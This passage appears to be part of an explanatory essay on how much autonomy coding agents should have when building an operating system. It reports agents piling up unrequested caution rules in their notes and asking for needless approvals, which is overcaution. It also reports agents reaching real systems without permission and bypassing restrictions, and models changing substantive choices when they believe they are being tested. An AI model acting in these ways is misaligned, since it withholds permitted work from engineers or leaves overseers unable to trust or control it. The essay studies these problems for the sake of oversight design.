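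Fable 5.2 can add to the problem by asking for approvals it doesn't need or holding back routine work, which Anthropic's prompting guide discusses under "Keep caution from piling up". Over a long run, the agents' own notes are one likely source of this caution. Suppose an agent erases a test disk by mistake and writes "ask before changing any disk" in the project's notes. Agents in later sessions won't know why the rule is there and may ask even about harmless changes to emulated disks. If a question arrives just after the engineer has gone to bed, the agent may lose eight hours. An engineer can prevent some of this by reviewing the agents' standing rules every day or two and deleting those that are no longer needed.

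Fable's cybersecurity safeguards cause a different kind of delay. A developer checking whether a program can write into the kernel's memory asks much the same questions as an attacker would, so the safeguards may pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. Linas, who writes a technology newsletter, reported in July that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes did this even with harmless security questions. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, notes that Anthropic made the safeguards more precise in Fable 5.1, so the problem may be smaller now, though the prompting guide for Fable 5.2 still has a section on refusals.

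An occasional answer from an older, weaker model does little harm in most software. But the flagged requests for an operating system are likely to concern memory protection, system calls and encryption, so the weaker model could handle some of the code that most needs a strong one. A person reviewing the system would have good reason to ask which model wrote or checked each of these parts.

### How much freedom should agents have?

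The strongest evidence for tighter supervision is that agents have already reached real systems without permission, and that Anthropic took months to find one of these cases. Better models don't necessarily remove the danger, because Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ones that bypass restrictions.

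Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence than it used to be. By Anthropic's measure, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

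OpenAI's research offers a partial answer, which supports giving agents more autonomy. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Safety tests may therefore make some agents look more dangerous than they are. However, the finding may not apply to Anthropic's models, and average success rates are a poor guide to the rare failures that do the most damage.

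Experience with coding agents also supports giving them more freedom. In an interview with Willison, an Anthropic employee recalled that people had to watch Claude Code closely when it came out in early 2025. The Fermat team later worked for more than a day without a researcher steering it. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic's safety judgements, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 remains low. Waiting for approval has risks too. The Spawn team argues that when changes pile up before release, users have to live with existing problems for longer.

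The evidence for autonomy is best where mistakes are easy to undo, and the worst incidents happened where agents could reach other people's systems, so it makes sense to give agents wide freedom inside a sealed environment and very little outside it. An agent that crashes a kernel in an emulator loses a few seconds, so asking permission for each test would gain nothing. A person should approve anything that sends a message, spends money, publishes code or changes a computer with somebody's files on it. If a team builds an operating system on an isolated network with an empty test laptop, a person might need to make only a handful of decisions in eight days. The most important would be whether to let anyone else install the result.
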